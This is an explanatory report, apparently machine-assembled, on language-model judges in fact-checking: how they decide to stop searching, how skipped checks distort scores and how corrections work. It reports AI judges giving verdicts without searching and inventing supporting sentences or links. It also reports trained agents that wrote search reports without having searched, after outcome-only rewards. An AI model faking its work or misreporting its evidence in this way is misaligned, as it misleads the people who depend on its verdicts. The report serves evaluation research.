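# Skipped checks and early verdicts by language-model judges in automated fact-checking

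## How a language model checks a claim, and where the check can be cut short

Automated fact-checking uses software to decide whether statements are true. The software is now often a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to answer questions and follow instructions. Developers use such models to score chatbots' answers, filter training data and grade the work of other AI systems. A language model in this role is called a judge. It receives a claim, an answer or another system's work and returns a verdict. A judge with tools can also gather evidence by searching the web, opening files or running code.

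In many current systems, a model with access to a search engine decides whether to search, when to stop and what to conclude, so it can give a confident verdict based on little or no evidence.

### From reading to looking things up

The first judges relied only on the text in front of them and their parametric knowledge, which is what a model knows from training without looking anything up. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes such a judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the item under evaluation, C is the context that the evaluator supplies, such as a marking scheme or a reference answer, and ŷ is the verdict. A prompt in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) instructs the judge to use "only your knowledge and reasoning" and to watch for warning signs such as oddly specific dates or false confidence. Some of those signs concern style more than truth, so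 a correct but obscure date can look as suspicious as an invented one.

According to You and colleagues, evaluators began using tools because judges lacked two kinds of evidence. Some facts lie outside the judge's knowledge, such as the current recommended dose of a drug. Others concern the state of a computer that no text records, such as whether a program really changed the file it reported changing. *OpenComputer* (2026) measures the second problem. On 120 computer tasks, a language model that judged from the agent's record agreed with human verdicts 95 times, while a hand-written program that inspected the final state of the software agreed 113 times. Many of the mistakes in such tasks are tiny on screen, like two entries typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring ones. The comparison shows how much the missing evidence matters, but not whether a judge that could fetch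 it would do so.

The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (January 2026) lists judges that use search engines, Python interpreters and theorem provers. This report mostly covers those that use search engines.

### From a text to a score

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole answer is not very useful. Evaluators split the text into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one checkable fact. The idea comes from FActScore, an early evaluator that computes the share of an answer's facts that Wikipedia articles confirm, as *VeriFact* (2025) summarises it. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, also splits answers into claims but checks them with Google Search instead of Wikipedia.

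*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) lists the steps SAFE follows for each claim. The model rewrites the claim so that it stands alone (replacing "he" with a name, for example), checks that it is relevant, writes a search query, receives the results and decides whether they support the claim. An answer can contain hundreds of claims, and each one needs several model calls as well as the searches. Much of the interest in skipping searches comes from the cost of this process.

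The last step turns the verdicts into a score. The simplest score is precision, the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims. Precision alone favours short, safe answers, so Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, combine it with a measure of how much the answer covers. If an answer has C claims and S of them find support, then

P = S / C, R = min(S / K, 1), F1@K = 2PR / (P + R),

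where K is the median number of claims in the answers for that subject area, and the score is zero if nothing finds support. Take an answer with 20 claims, 15 of them supported, in an area where K is 25. Precision is 0.75, coverage is 0.60 and the score is 0.67. VeriScore, as the metric is usually written, is the average of these scores over all the prompts in the area. The formula sees only S. A verdict that rests on three good sources and a verdict that rests on none count the same.

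### When the program fixes the number of searches

One small claim is enough to show the difference between designs. "The founder of Acme was born in France" is an invented example from Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, who built it so that a judge needs three passages:

- the founder passage: Mira founded Acme;
- the birthplace passage: Mira was born in Alder;
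- the country passage: Alder is a city in France.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes SAFE as running five searches on every claim. Before each search, the model writes a query based on the claim and all earlier results. In a good run, it first searches for who founded Acme and retrieves the founder passage. It can then search for where Mira was born, and after that for which country Alder is in, leaving two searches for confirmation. The model waits until after the fifth search to reason over the results and decide whether they support the claim.

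The steps have to be done in order, because nobody can search for Alder before learning that Mira was born there. *MemMachine* (2026), a paper on memory systems for AI agents, calls this the late binding problem, in which the right query for a later step depends on the answer to an earlier one. Better ranking of the results from a single query does not solve this problem.

VeriScore instead searches only once, using the claim itself as the query. The judge reads up to ten results, each with a title, a link and a snippet, the few lines of text that a search engine prints under a link. The Acme claim is a poor query because the country passage shares no content word with it except "France", so the search may well return the founder passage and nothing about Alder. The judge should then call the claim inconclusive, because Song and colleagues count a claim as supported only when the results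 support all of its parts. Of 320 claims that their human annotators checked against search results, 55% were supported, and 40% had at least one part that the results neither supported nor contradicted. Sometimes the results covered the parts of a claim but did not confirm the connection between them. VeriScore labels both inconclusive and contradicted claims "unsupported", so its score does not distinguish a false claim from one that a single search could not settle.

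A fixed number of searches prevents the model from stopping early but does not guarantee progress. A model can use all five of SAFE's searches on rewordings of "Acme founder born in France" and never search for Alder. The number also does not depend on the claim's difficulty, so a claim that Paris is the capital of France gets as many searches as the Acme claim.

### When the judge decides to stop

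In the other main design, the model chooses at each step whether to give a verdict or send another query. FIRE, a fact-checking system from 2024, and the judge in HalluHard both work this way. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about audio recordings, uses the same type of judge for knowledge questions. The judge writes queries, assesses the results and searches again if it needs more evidence. The sufficiency decision is the judge's decision that it has enough evidence to stop.

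Pavlíček and colleagues separate that decision from the verdict. Their "adaptive gate" starts with a search for the claim itself. A program then selects at most eight passages, the evidence packet that the judge will read. The model reports whether the packet suffices and, if not, which fact is missing. If the packet contains the founder and birthplace passages, for example, the model can identify Alder's country as the missing fact, and the search runs again. After at most three rounds, the judge reads the final packet and gives its verdict.

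So the Acme claim might take three searches, or two if one query returns two of the passages, and a claim about the capital of France might take none. This saves searches but risks ending the check too early. The check can now stop at any step, and the same model that will give the verdict usually estimates whether it knows enough to give it.

Some systems can skip a check before the loop begins. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the model first fills in a short form about the text, with yes-or-no fields such as whether running code might help or whether the text involves arithmetic that needs careful checking. The answers determine which tools run. If the model wrongly answers "no", the check never starts, and no later step restores it.

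### What a shortcut looks like in a trace

A trace is the recorded sequence of a model's reasoning, tool calls, results and final answer. The definitions below rely only on what a reader can see in the trace and on knowledge of what the claim requires.

| Failure | What the trace contains | In the Acme example |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict without search | A verdict and no query, although the judge had a search tool | The judge answers "true" at once |
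| One query, then a stop | One query, results that leave part of the claim open, then a verdict of true or false | The founder passage arrives and no query about Mira follows |
| Page not opened | A link to a relevant page, no action that opens it, and a verdict on a detail missing from the snippet | The snippet introduces Mira; her birthplace stands further down the page |
| Link filled in from memory | A step in the reasoning that no retrieved passage contains | "Alder is in France", without a source |
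| Evidence found but not followed | Passages that settle the claim, and a verdict that disagrees with them | All three passages are in the packet and the verdict is "false" |

A verdict is premature if the judge gives it before gathering enough evidence to settle the claim. This happens when the judge stops after one inadequate query, leaves the decisive page unopened, or supplies a connecting fact from memory. These failures often occur together. For example, a judge that never asks about Alder has to get the country some other way, such as from memory.

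Verdicts without search are the easiest to count, because a program can check whether the trace contains a query. The count doesn't show whether skipping the search did any harm. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025), a study of how to train search agents, defines "No Search" as answering from internal knowledge "even when the question requires external or up-to-date information". The trace doesn't record whether a claim requires such information, so somebody has to judge that for each claim. Outside fact-checking, the error analysis in *Mind2Web 2* (2025) found that systems sometimes supplied information from memory on web-research tasks, most of which called for an online search.

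Researchers can identify unopened pages only if the system logs searching and reading as separate actions. *OpenResearcher* (2026) does this with separate tools for searching, opening a page and finding a phrase within it. SAFE has no tool for opening pages. In one case reported by Fan and colleagues, the claim was that leptoquarks, which are hypothetical particles, contribute to a rare particle decay, and its source was a review article. SAFE's judge answered "no", noting that the snippets showed only a general review and that it had not seen the full text. A judge that had fetched the article found the discussion and answered "yes", as did the human annotators. SAFE's design cut the check short, since its model could not have opened the article. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), a later evaluator called FaStFact gives its judge longer passages from whole documents for this reason.

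A link that a model supplies from memory may be correct or invented to complete the argument, and the two look the same in the written answer. Similarly, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *LogicGraph* that models solving pure logic problems, which involve no search, frequently made up intermediate steps to reach the conclusion they had to prove. With the Acme claim, a reader can at least check whether any retrieved passage places Alder in France.

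Unlike the other failures, not following the evidence can happen even after a thorough search. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports judges that listed evidence for and against a claim and then gave a one-sided verdict. More searching would not have helped in these cases, because the judges had already listed evidence against their verdicts.

People often call skipped checks and early verdicts laziness. The word is harmless if it only means that the record shows few actions, but a short record does not establish a motive. An instruction to be brief, a broken search tool, a limit on the number of calls or high (and perhaps justified) confidence could each produce one. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave tool-using judges a false note that an expert had already reviewed the work in question, and counted how often correct verdicts turned wrong. They describe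 one fault as "under-investigation", in which the judge stops at the first sign that agrees with the note. If low effort were the general cause, judges that took more steps should have gone wrong less often. The two open-weight judges, whose trained parameters are public, fitted that expectation, but for the two Claude models from Anthropic the error rate rose with the number of steps. Difficult cases may both take more steps and invite more errors, so the pattern does not establish what caused the mistakes. It is still evidence against attributing every bad verdict to too little work.

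### Errors and economies that resemble shortcuts

Many claims, such as "Paris is the capital of France", need no search, and skipping it saves money. Some evaluators do this by design. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) describes how FaStFact labels a claim directly when the model's confidence passes a threshold of 0.995 and sends the rest to a web search. Stopping a check early can also be sound. When the judge in HalluHard checks code for invented packages, it is prompted to stop checking a category once it finds an invented package, since one is enough to fail the code.

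*Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines two errors for single steps of a search agent. Over-search is a search whose answer the model could have produced from its own knowledge and the earlier steps. Under-search is a step without a search that ends in a wrong answer. To measure over-search, the researchers had the model answer the same sub-question from memory and compared the results. For Search-R1, a small model, 27.7% of searches were unnecessary by this measure. The definition of under-search is more awkward because it depends on whether the answer was right. A lucky guess that Alder is in France would not count as under-search, but a reasoning slip that no search could have prevented would. For a judge, it seems better to ask separately whether it searched and whether it had good grounds not to.

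Failed retrieval is a different problem, in which the judge searches for the evidence but the search engine doesn't return it. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) distinguishes a retrieval gap, where the agent never obtained the needed documents, from a utilization gap, where it had them and still answered wrongly. Retrieval gaps made up most of the errors in five of the six agents it examined. Some were "last-hop" gaps, where the agent reached relevant documents but missed those that contained the answer, much as a judge might learn about Mira and Alder but never see the country passage. A last-hop gap can occur whether or not the judge stopped early, so the two cases have to be separated by reading the queries in the trace. Retrieval failed if the judge searched for "Alder country" and got useless results, whereas the judge stopped one step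 early if the trace contains no such query.

A judge can also misread the source it is given. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a test of legal citations, OpenAI's GPT-5 was given a page about competition among Atlantic City casinos and a citation for the principle that courts must read statements in context. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supplied a supporting sentence that does not appear on the page. The verdict alone would look the same if the judge had never opened the source.

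A judge should abstain, returning "not enough information" instead of true or false, only when the evidence does not settle the claim. Pavlíček and colleagues describe a claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to their country. The search returned a sentence that refutes it. The judge's written reasoning correctly concluded that the passage refuted the claim, but the judge entered "supported" in the verdict field. A safety rule in the surrounding program then checked for a supporting passage, found none and changed the verdict to "not enough information". Anyone who saw only that final label would probably have wrongly blamed the search.

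## When it is a mistake to stop searching, and how skipped checks distort a score

Skipping a search is a mistake when the search would have been worth more than it cost. To put numbers on this, let p be the judge's probability that the claim is true, L the loss from a wrong verdict, r the chance that a search settles the matter, and c the cost of the search in the same units as L. A judge that stops now does best to give the more probable verdict, which is wrong with probability min(p, 1−p), the smaller of p and 1−p. Its expected loss is L × min(p, 1−p). A search removes that loss with probability r and otherwise changes nothing, so searching pays when

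r × L × min(p, 1−p) > c.

If L = 1 and r = 0.8, a judge that is 95% sure of its verdict estimates the gain from searching as 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. If it should be only 75% sure, the correct figure is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. At any search cost between 0.04 and 0.20, overconfidence alone makes the judge stop when it should have searched, even though it applied the rule correctly.

Underestimating r has the same effect. At 75% confidence, a judge that put r at 0.2 would expect a gain of 0.05 instead of 0.20. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes some early stopping to agents underestimating the value of more information.

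Search fees are low enough that the rule usually favours searching. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested four OpenAI and Anthropic models at a fee of $10 per 1,000 searches, or one cent each. At that price and with r = 0.8, a judge that is rightly 95% sure should search whenever a wrong verdict would cost more than 25 cents. FaStFact skips the search above 99.5% confidence, which would make sense for errors that cost less than $2.50. These figures leave out the delay and the extra text the model must process. An r of 0.8 is realistic for easy lookups. On questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained, Kale found that the models answered none correctly without a search and 67% to 84% correctly after exactly one.

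### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If accepting a false claim causes a loss of A and rejecting a true one causes a loss of B, the expected loss without a search is the smaller of (1−p) × A and p × B. With A = 5 and B = 1, a judge that is 95% sure a claim is true gains 0.20 from searching, compared with 0.04 when both errors are weighted equally. A judge that screens medical advice should therefore search more than one that grades trivia, even at the same confidence.

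It also assumes that the judge must choose between true and false. The case for searching is weaker if the judge can abstain for a small penalty. If that penalty is 0.1, for example, the judge at 75% confidence would abstain rather than risk a loss of 0.25, and the gain from searching would fall from 0.20 to 0.08. Some systems search before they abstain. In the one described in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), the judge searches only when unsure and abstains only if it is still unsure afterwards.

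A more serious simplification is that the rule looks only one search ahead. The claim that Acme's founder was born in France needs three passages, so the first search cannot settle it. Its r is therefore zero, and a judge following the rule would stop before searching at all. But if each of the three searches succeeds with probability 0.9, together they settle the claim with probability 0.73, which is worth 0.18 to a judge at 75% confidence. With a penalty of 0.05 per search, the total penalty is at most 0.15, so the judge should start. *DRNOISE* (2026) models searching and stopping as a sequence of this kind.

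Finally, a search can mislead the model, and *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) uses a version of the rule that allows for this. In its question-answering task, a correct answer earns 1 point without retrieval and γ points after it, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If the model would be right with probability p₁ when it answers directly and p₂ after retrieval, it should retrieve when γ × p₂ is at least p₁. If retrieval tends to confuse the model, p₂ is smaller than p₁ and the model should answer directly.

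### Why a judge might search too little

The most direct evidence is for overconfidence. Ding and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts. The model answered 23% of them correctly without retrieval and 58% when it always retrieved. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.618. With accuracy that low, most of the gap must be overconfidence. Rescaling the stated confidence against questions with known answers cut the calibration error to 0.029.

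The same model could do the arithmetic when it was given the probabilities. In a puzzle with three boxes and one prize, it had to choose between paying to look inside a box and guessing. It followed the best policy in 94% of cases when the prompt supplied the probabilities and in 23% when it did not. On PopQA, however, supplying the rescaled confidence helped only slightly, raising retrieval from 61% to 65% of questions and the average reward from 0.283 to 0.293.

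Searching can increase overconfidence, which may explain why some judges stop after one query. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of a small Qwen model on questions that all three got wrong. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one page, average confidence in these wrong answers was 86% without tools, 91% with a search tool and 97% after reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) with search. With L = 1 and r = 0.8, the rise from 86% to 97% cuts the apparent gain from another search from 0.11 to below 0.03. On mathematics problems, tools that run code lowered confidence in wrong answers. Xuan and colleagues attribute the overconfidence from searching to noise in search results, but their comparison doesn't isolate that cause, and they didn't measure when the models stopped searching.

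*Last Step Matters* (2026) also reports substantial overconfidence in agents on long web-search tasks. At the end of a run, their mean confidence was 65%, with a calibration error of 0.34. Calibration was worse at intermediate steps, when an agent must decide whether to continue. Kale concludes that commercial models become overconfident once they can search, but the paper's figures only partly support this. With search, GPT-5-mini's calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.27, and its accuracy was 85%. A model that is right 85% of the time can be overconfident by at most 15 points on average, so some of that error must be underconfidence.

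Another hypothesis is that models try to save tokens, the units of text that developers pay for. If so, stating a price should change their behaviour in a sensible way, but it does so only weakly. With its reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B retrieved for 98% of PopQA questions, almost regardless of the price. With reasoning on, Ding and colleagues found that the model used a cruder rule, answering if it came up with a plausible candidate and retrieving otherwise.

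*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports similar results for agents that first rate the evidence they find. Writing the stopping rule or the search price into the prompt only partly aligned their stopping with their own ratings. When the prompt stated a budget, they tended to stop at the deadline regardless of the evidence. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, stopped after a single useless result even without such instructions. Deliberate cost-saving seems unlikely to explain how these agents behaved. A habit of brevity learned in training might explain it, but these experiments don't test that.

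A third hypothesis concerns training that rewards only the final answer. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) compares three well-known recipes for training search agents, all of which reward the outcome. One of them, R1-Searcher, adds a bonus for using search. A pure outcome reward doesn't penalize searching, so under the stopping rule it should encourage more of it. But the model may not learn from this reward which searches helped. A common training method compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces the better ones. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from their searches. This problem could be worse in fact-checking, because where 80% of the claims are true, a judge that always answers "true" without searching already gets 80% of the available reward.

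*MultiAgent-OPD* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a team of agents built on one small model. A leader assigned subtasks, searchers gathered evidence and an answerer wrote the answer. When the searchers' reward depended only on the final answer, the share of runs with no search rose from 0.5% to 100% between training steps 300 and 400. Accuracy fell from 26% to 22%, and later to 19%. The agents kept writing search reports without searching. Over the same 100 steps, the share of runs that produced a final answer rose from 50% to 99%, so skipping the search may have been the easiest way to finish.

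Sun and colleagues caution that the experiment does not separate the effects of each training choice. Searching collapsed even though the leader still received a small bonus for search activity. A simpler two-agent version, trained mostly on final answers with a small bonus for the searcher, kept making about three searches per question.

Results from other tools conflict. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model rewarded only for accuracy made about one tool call per visual task, while a model first trained in tool use made three to five. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, found that outcome-only rewards increased tool calls on mathematics problems as training went on. Adding a reward for efficiency cut the calls by more than 60% without loss of accuracy. Outcome rewards seem to control the amount of tool use poorly,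 and whether a model makes too many or too few calls seems to depend on the task and the rest of its training.

Zeng and colleagues also found that the same model made too many tool calls on some problems and too few on others. They estimated how often each model could solve each problem unaided by sampling 1,024 answers without tools. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 tool calls on problems that it nearly always solved unaided, yet often made none on problems that it solved less than a fifth of the time. They suggest that the model wrongly treated the second group as already solved, which would again be overconfidence, on the problems where a check is most useful.

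### How unchecked acceptances change a score

The stopping rule evaluates one verdict at a time, but a score combines many. Mistakes in the same direction therefore add up, while those in opposite directions partly cancel.

A system that makes 1,000 claims, 800 of them true, should score 80%. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of the true claims it checks and rejects 90% of the false ones. If it checks every claim, it accepts 760 true and 20 false claims, which gives a score of 78%. The score is only two points too low despite 60 mistakes, because the 20 wrong acceptances offset half of the 40 wrong rejections.

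Now suppose the judge accepts a random half of the claims without checking them. That half contains 400 true and 100 false claims. From the other half it accepts 380 true and 10 false ones, which makes 890 acceptances and a score of 89%. Mistakes rise to 130, of which 110 are wrong acceptances. Specificity halves from 90% to 45%, but sensitivity rises from 95% to 97.5%, so a developer who tested this judge only on true claims would conclude that it had improved.

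In general, if the judge accepts a share s of the claims unchecked, then

reported share = s + (1 − s) × share reported with full checking.

A second system is worse, with only 750 true claims in 1,000, and would score about 74% with full checking. If the judge accepts 80% of its claims unchecked, it scores 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.7375, or about 95%, and overtakes the better system's 89%. The judge might check one system's claims less often if that system wrote more fluently or about more familiar subjects. If the judge checks every claim from the better system, it needs to accept only just over 16% of the worse system's claims unchecked to put the worse system ahead.

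The same effect occurs in scores that also reward coverage. In the earlier example, the answer with 20 claims, 15 of them supported, had an F1@K of 0.67. If the judge accepted the other five claims without checking them, the score would rise to 0.89.

All this assumes that the judge skips true and false claims at the same rate. Suppose instead that the 500 unchecked claims are all true, because the judge skips the search only for claims it can judge correctly without one. It then accepts those 500, plus 285 true and 20 false claims from the rest, and reports 80.5%, which is closer to the truth than the score from full checking. The share of claims judged without a search therefore does not determine the distortion.

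### Correcting for known error rates

Epidemiologists have long had the same problem with imperfect medical tests. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for estimating how common a disease is from the results of a screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for judges in two steps. The claims that a judge accepts are the true ones it gets right and the false ones it gets wrong, so

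reported share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share).

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the first system with full checking, this is (0.78 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.68 / 0.85 = 80%. With half the claims accepted unchecked, it is (0.89 + 0.45 − 1) / (0.975 + 0.45 − 1) = 0.34 / 0.425, which is again 80%.

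The corrected score becomes less precise as the judge checks less. Its standard error, the typical size of the random error in an estimate, grows because the correction formula divides by a smaller number. For 1,000 claims and exactly known error rates, it rises from about 1.5 to 2.3 points. The standard error of the uncorrected score falls from 1.3 to 1.0 points, so that score looks more precise.

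In practice, somebody has to estimate sensitivity and specificity by running the judge on claims that people have already labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that includes this uncertainty:

variance = [x(1−x)/n + (1−t)² × b(1−b)/m₀ + t² × a(1−a)/m₁] / (a + b − 1)².

Here x is the reported share, t the corrected share, a the sensitivity and b the specificity. The judge scores n claims, and people have labelled m₁ claims as true and m₀ as false. The standard error is the square root of the variance. The last column below applies the formula with 100 claims labelled true and 100 labelled false.

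| System and share accepted unchecked | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported | Corrected | Standard error, rates known | Standard error, rates estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system, none | 95% | 90% | 78% | 80% | 1.5 points | 2.7 points |
| First system, half | 97.5% | 45% | 89% | 80% | 2.3 points | 4.4 points |
| Second system, four fifths | 99% | 18% | 95% | 75% | 4.1 points | 8.3 points |

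The correction restores the right order of the two systems, but with 200 labels for each, the five-point difference between them could easily be due to chance.

The correction works well with an accurate judge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. The correction moved a raw rate of around 20% by less than one point. It affects low rates more. With the same error rates, a raw 5% would become about 2%, since most of the apparent matches would be false.

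Lee and colleagues tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. Their 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but were 18 to 27 points wide. None of the seven judges they assessed on this benchmark was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat using the same number of human labels on the test itself, although a judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

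### When the correction fails

The formula is accurate only if the judge's error rates were measured under the same conditions as the score. Suppose that a developer measures 95% and 90% while the judge checks everything, and a later update makes it accept half of the claims unchecked. The developer sees a reported share of 89% and calculates (0.89 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.85 = 93%. The system has not changed, so the corrected score should still be 80%, and the correction has moved the raw score further from that figure. The opposite update causes a larger error. If the judge skipped half of the claims when the error rates were measured and then began to check everything, the corrected score would fall from 80% to 54%.

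The same error can arise between systems. Correcting with the full-checking rates raises the second system's score from 95% to 99.7%, so the worse system still ranks first. Lee and colleagues assume that the judge's error rates are the same on the labelled claims and on the test, which is false if the judge checks one system less than another. Their correction does allow the share of true claims to differ between the two sets, which is an advantage over some other corrections.

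Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows such a failure with real data. Two judges graded answers by two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but both judges assessed its answers much less reliably than Qwen's. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw scores put Gemma 13 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models made this wrong ranking look even more certain, putting Gemma 33 points behind with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points.

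Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. It was this wide because the calculation divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which was only 0.09 for Mistral Large on Gemma's answers, and dividing by such a small number magnifies every error in the inputs. Fiedler got better results from PPI++, which starts from the human labels for each model and uses the judge's scores only to refine them. It put Gemma ahead, though by about 15 points instead of 5. Fiedler's study does not attribute the differences between models to skipped searches, but unequal checking would produce the same statistical problem.

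Too few labels can make the corrected rate meaningless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a judge that checked whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

The score from a judge that accepts everything cannot be corrected, because its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is 0%, so the correction formula gives zero divided by zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with a transaction agent in which the judge flagged no faults and human reviewers confirmed 23. Reweighting could not recover those faults because there was no signal to reweight. Even in batches where the judge flagged faults, it caught only about one in five of the fault patterns, and the paper treats the corrected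 rates as accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

### Rejecting or abstaining without checking

A judge can also reject a claim without checking it, for instance because it treats a missing source as proof that the claim is false. The reported share is then (1 − s) times the share with full checking. If the judge rejects half of the first system's claims unchecked, it reports 39% instead of 78%. Sensitivity falls to 47.5% and specificity rises to 95%. The correction still gives 0.34 / 0.425 = 80%, with a standard error of 3.6 points if the error rates are known and about 10 points with 200 labels. Precision falls more than with unchecked acceptances because most of the claims are true, so the estimate depends heavily on the sensitivity.

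It also takes fewer unchecked rejections than unchecked acceptances to reverse a ranking. If the judge checks every claim from the second system, which then scores about 74%, the first system falls behind once the judge rejects 5.5% of its claims unchecked. Because most claims are true, each extra percentage point of unchecked rejections lowers the first system's score by 0.78 points, while each point of unchecked acceptances raises it by only 0.22.

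The effect of abstention depends on how the evaluator counts it. VeriScore counts inconclusive claims as unsupported, so abstaining on half the claims would lower the share of supported claims to 39%, just as unchecked rejections do. An evaluator that leaves out abstentions would report 390 acceptances among 500 judged claims, which is again 78%, but with a larger standard error because the sample is smaller.

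That holds only if the judge abstains at random. Suppose false claims are harder to settle, and the judge abstains on 150 of them and on 350 true claims. The remaining 500 claims include 450 true ones, and the judge labels 86.5% of the 500 true. The Rogan–Gladen formula corrects this to 90%, which is right for the claims the judge decided but ten points too high for the system as a whole.

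## Experiments in which the judge decides whether to search

*FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) examined the effect of skipped searches by letting a judge decide whether to search, counting its searches, and then forcing or forbidding them. The models it used are now old, but few later studies vary searching so directly.

### The answer-or-query rule

FIRE takes one atomic claim and returns "true" or "false", with no option to abstain. Xie and colleagues write its choice between a verdict and another query as

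f(c, E, k) = a verdict if the model is confident, a query if it is not,

where c is the claim, E the evidence found so far and k the model's parametric knowledge. E starts empty, so the first decision rests on memory alone. If the model writes a query, the program sends it to Google, adds the snippets to E and asks again. Once the number of searches reaches a fixed limit, the program demands a verdict.

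FIRE prompts the model to answer if the "KNOWLEDGE" it has been given allows a confident decision, and to search otherwise. It does not measure the model's confidence. A model that followed the prompt literally would always search when the list of knowledge was empty. In practice, the models often answered without searching, as Xie and colleagues wanted for easy claims.

The experiments used four existing sets of labelled claims: Factcheck-Bench (631 claims, 159 of them false) for tuning, and FacTool-QA (233, 56 false), FELM-WK (184, 85 false) and BingCheck (142, 42 false) for testing. They excluded claims labelled "not supported" from Factcheck-Bench and BingCheck. The evidence doesn't show whether these claims are true or false, so excluding them makes the task easier for a judge that cannot abstain.

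FIRE scored about as well as older frameworks, and Xie and colleagues report that it cut model fees by a factor of 7.6 and search fees by a factor of 16.5. Both figures are for GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, and compare FIRE with the average of the other frameworks. Against SAFE alone, the factors were about 3 and 15. With the larger GPT-4o, they were about 2 and 5.

### How often the models searched

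Xie and colleagues paid about $0.00105 per search, so dividing the search bill by that price gives the number of searches. SAFE's bill for the 559 test claims was $2.93, or 5.0 searches per claim. SAFE is built to make exactly five, which suggests that this estimate is sound. By the same calculation, FIRE made 1.0 searches per claim with GPT-4o and 0.34 with GPT-4o-mini, so at least roughly two thirds of the claims got no search with GPT-4o-mini.

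The table applies this to Factcheck-Bench, on which Xie and colleagues ran nine models. F1 on false claims combines specificity with the share of the judge's rejections that are correct.

| Model | Searches per claim (inferred) | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.7 | 84% | 74% | 0.67 |
| o1-preview | 1.2 | 86% | 75% | 0.69 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1.3 | 81% | 73% | 0.64 |
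| o1-mini | 1.7 | 81% | 71% | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.8 | 67% | 66% | 0.50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.2 | 81% | 79% | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 2.2 | 79% | 79% | 0.66 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.5 | 79% | 85% | 0.69 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 3.4 | 74% | 72% | 0.57 |

Models that searched more did not have higher F1 scores. LLaMA searched most and had the second-lowest F1, while GPT-4o-mini searched least and scored within 0.02 of the best. However, among the seven commercial models, the three that searched most rejected 79% to 85% of the false claims, compared with 71% to 75% for the other four. The models that searched more also tended to reject more true claims, a trade-off that F1 does not show. Other differences between the models could explain this pattern.

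Xie and colleagues noticed that some searches were useless because models kept sending nearly identical queries, even when told to look for something new. Stopping the search loop after two similar queries or results in a row cut GPT-4o-mini's search costs by a third without lowering its F1.

The models also searched less when they wrote out their reasoning. With written reasoning, GPT-4o-mini judged most BingCheck claims without a search. When the prompt allowed only an answer or a search query, it searched at least once for most of them. Across the three test sets, removing the written reasoning raised its searches from 0.34 to 1.0 per claim, but raised GPT-4o's only from 1.0 to 1.2. Ding and colleagues saw something similar in Qwen3-8B, which retrieved for nearly every question when its reasoning was turned off.

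Reasoning may make the model more confident because it recalls relevant facts as it writes, in which case the confidence is justified. It may also produce a fluent argument that persuades the model whether or not it is right. On BingCheck the confidence seems to have been at least partly justified, since F1 on false claims was 0.70 with reasoning and 0.62 without it, even though the model searched more without reasoning. On FELM-WK, F1 was lower with reasoning (0.53) than without it (0.57).

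### Forcing and forbidding searches

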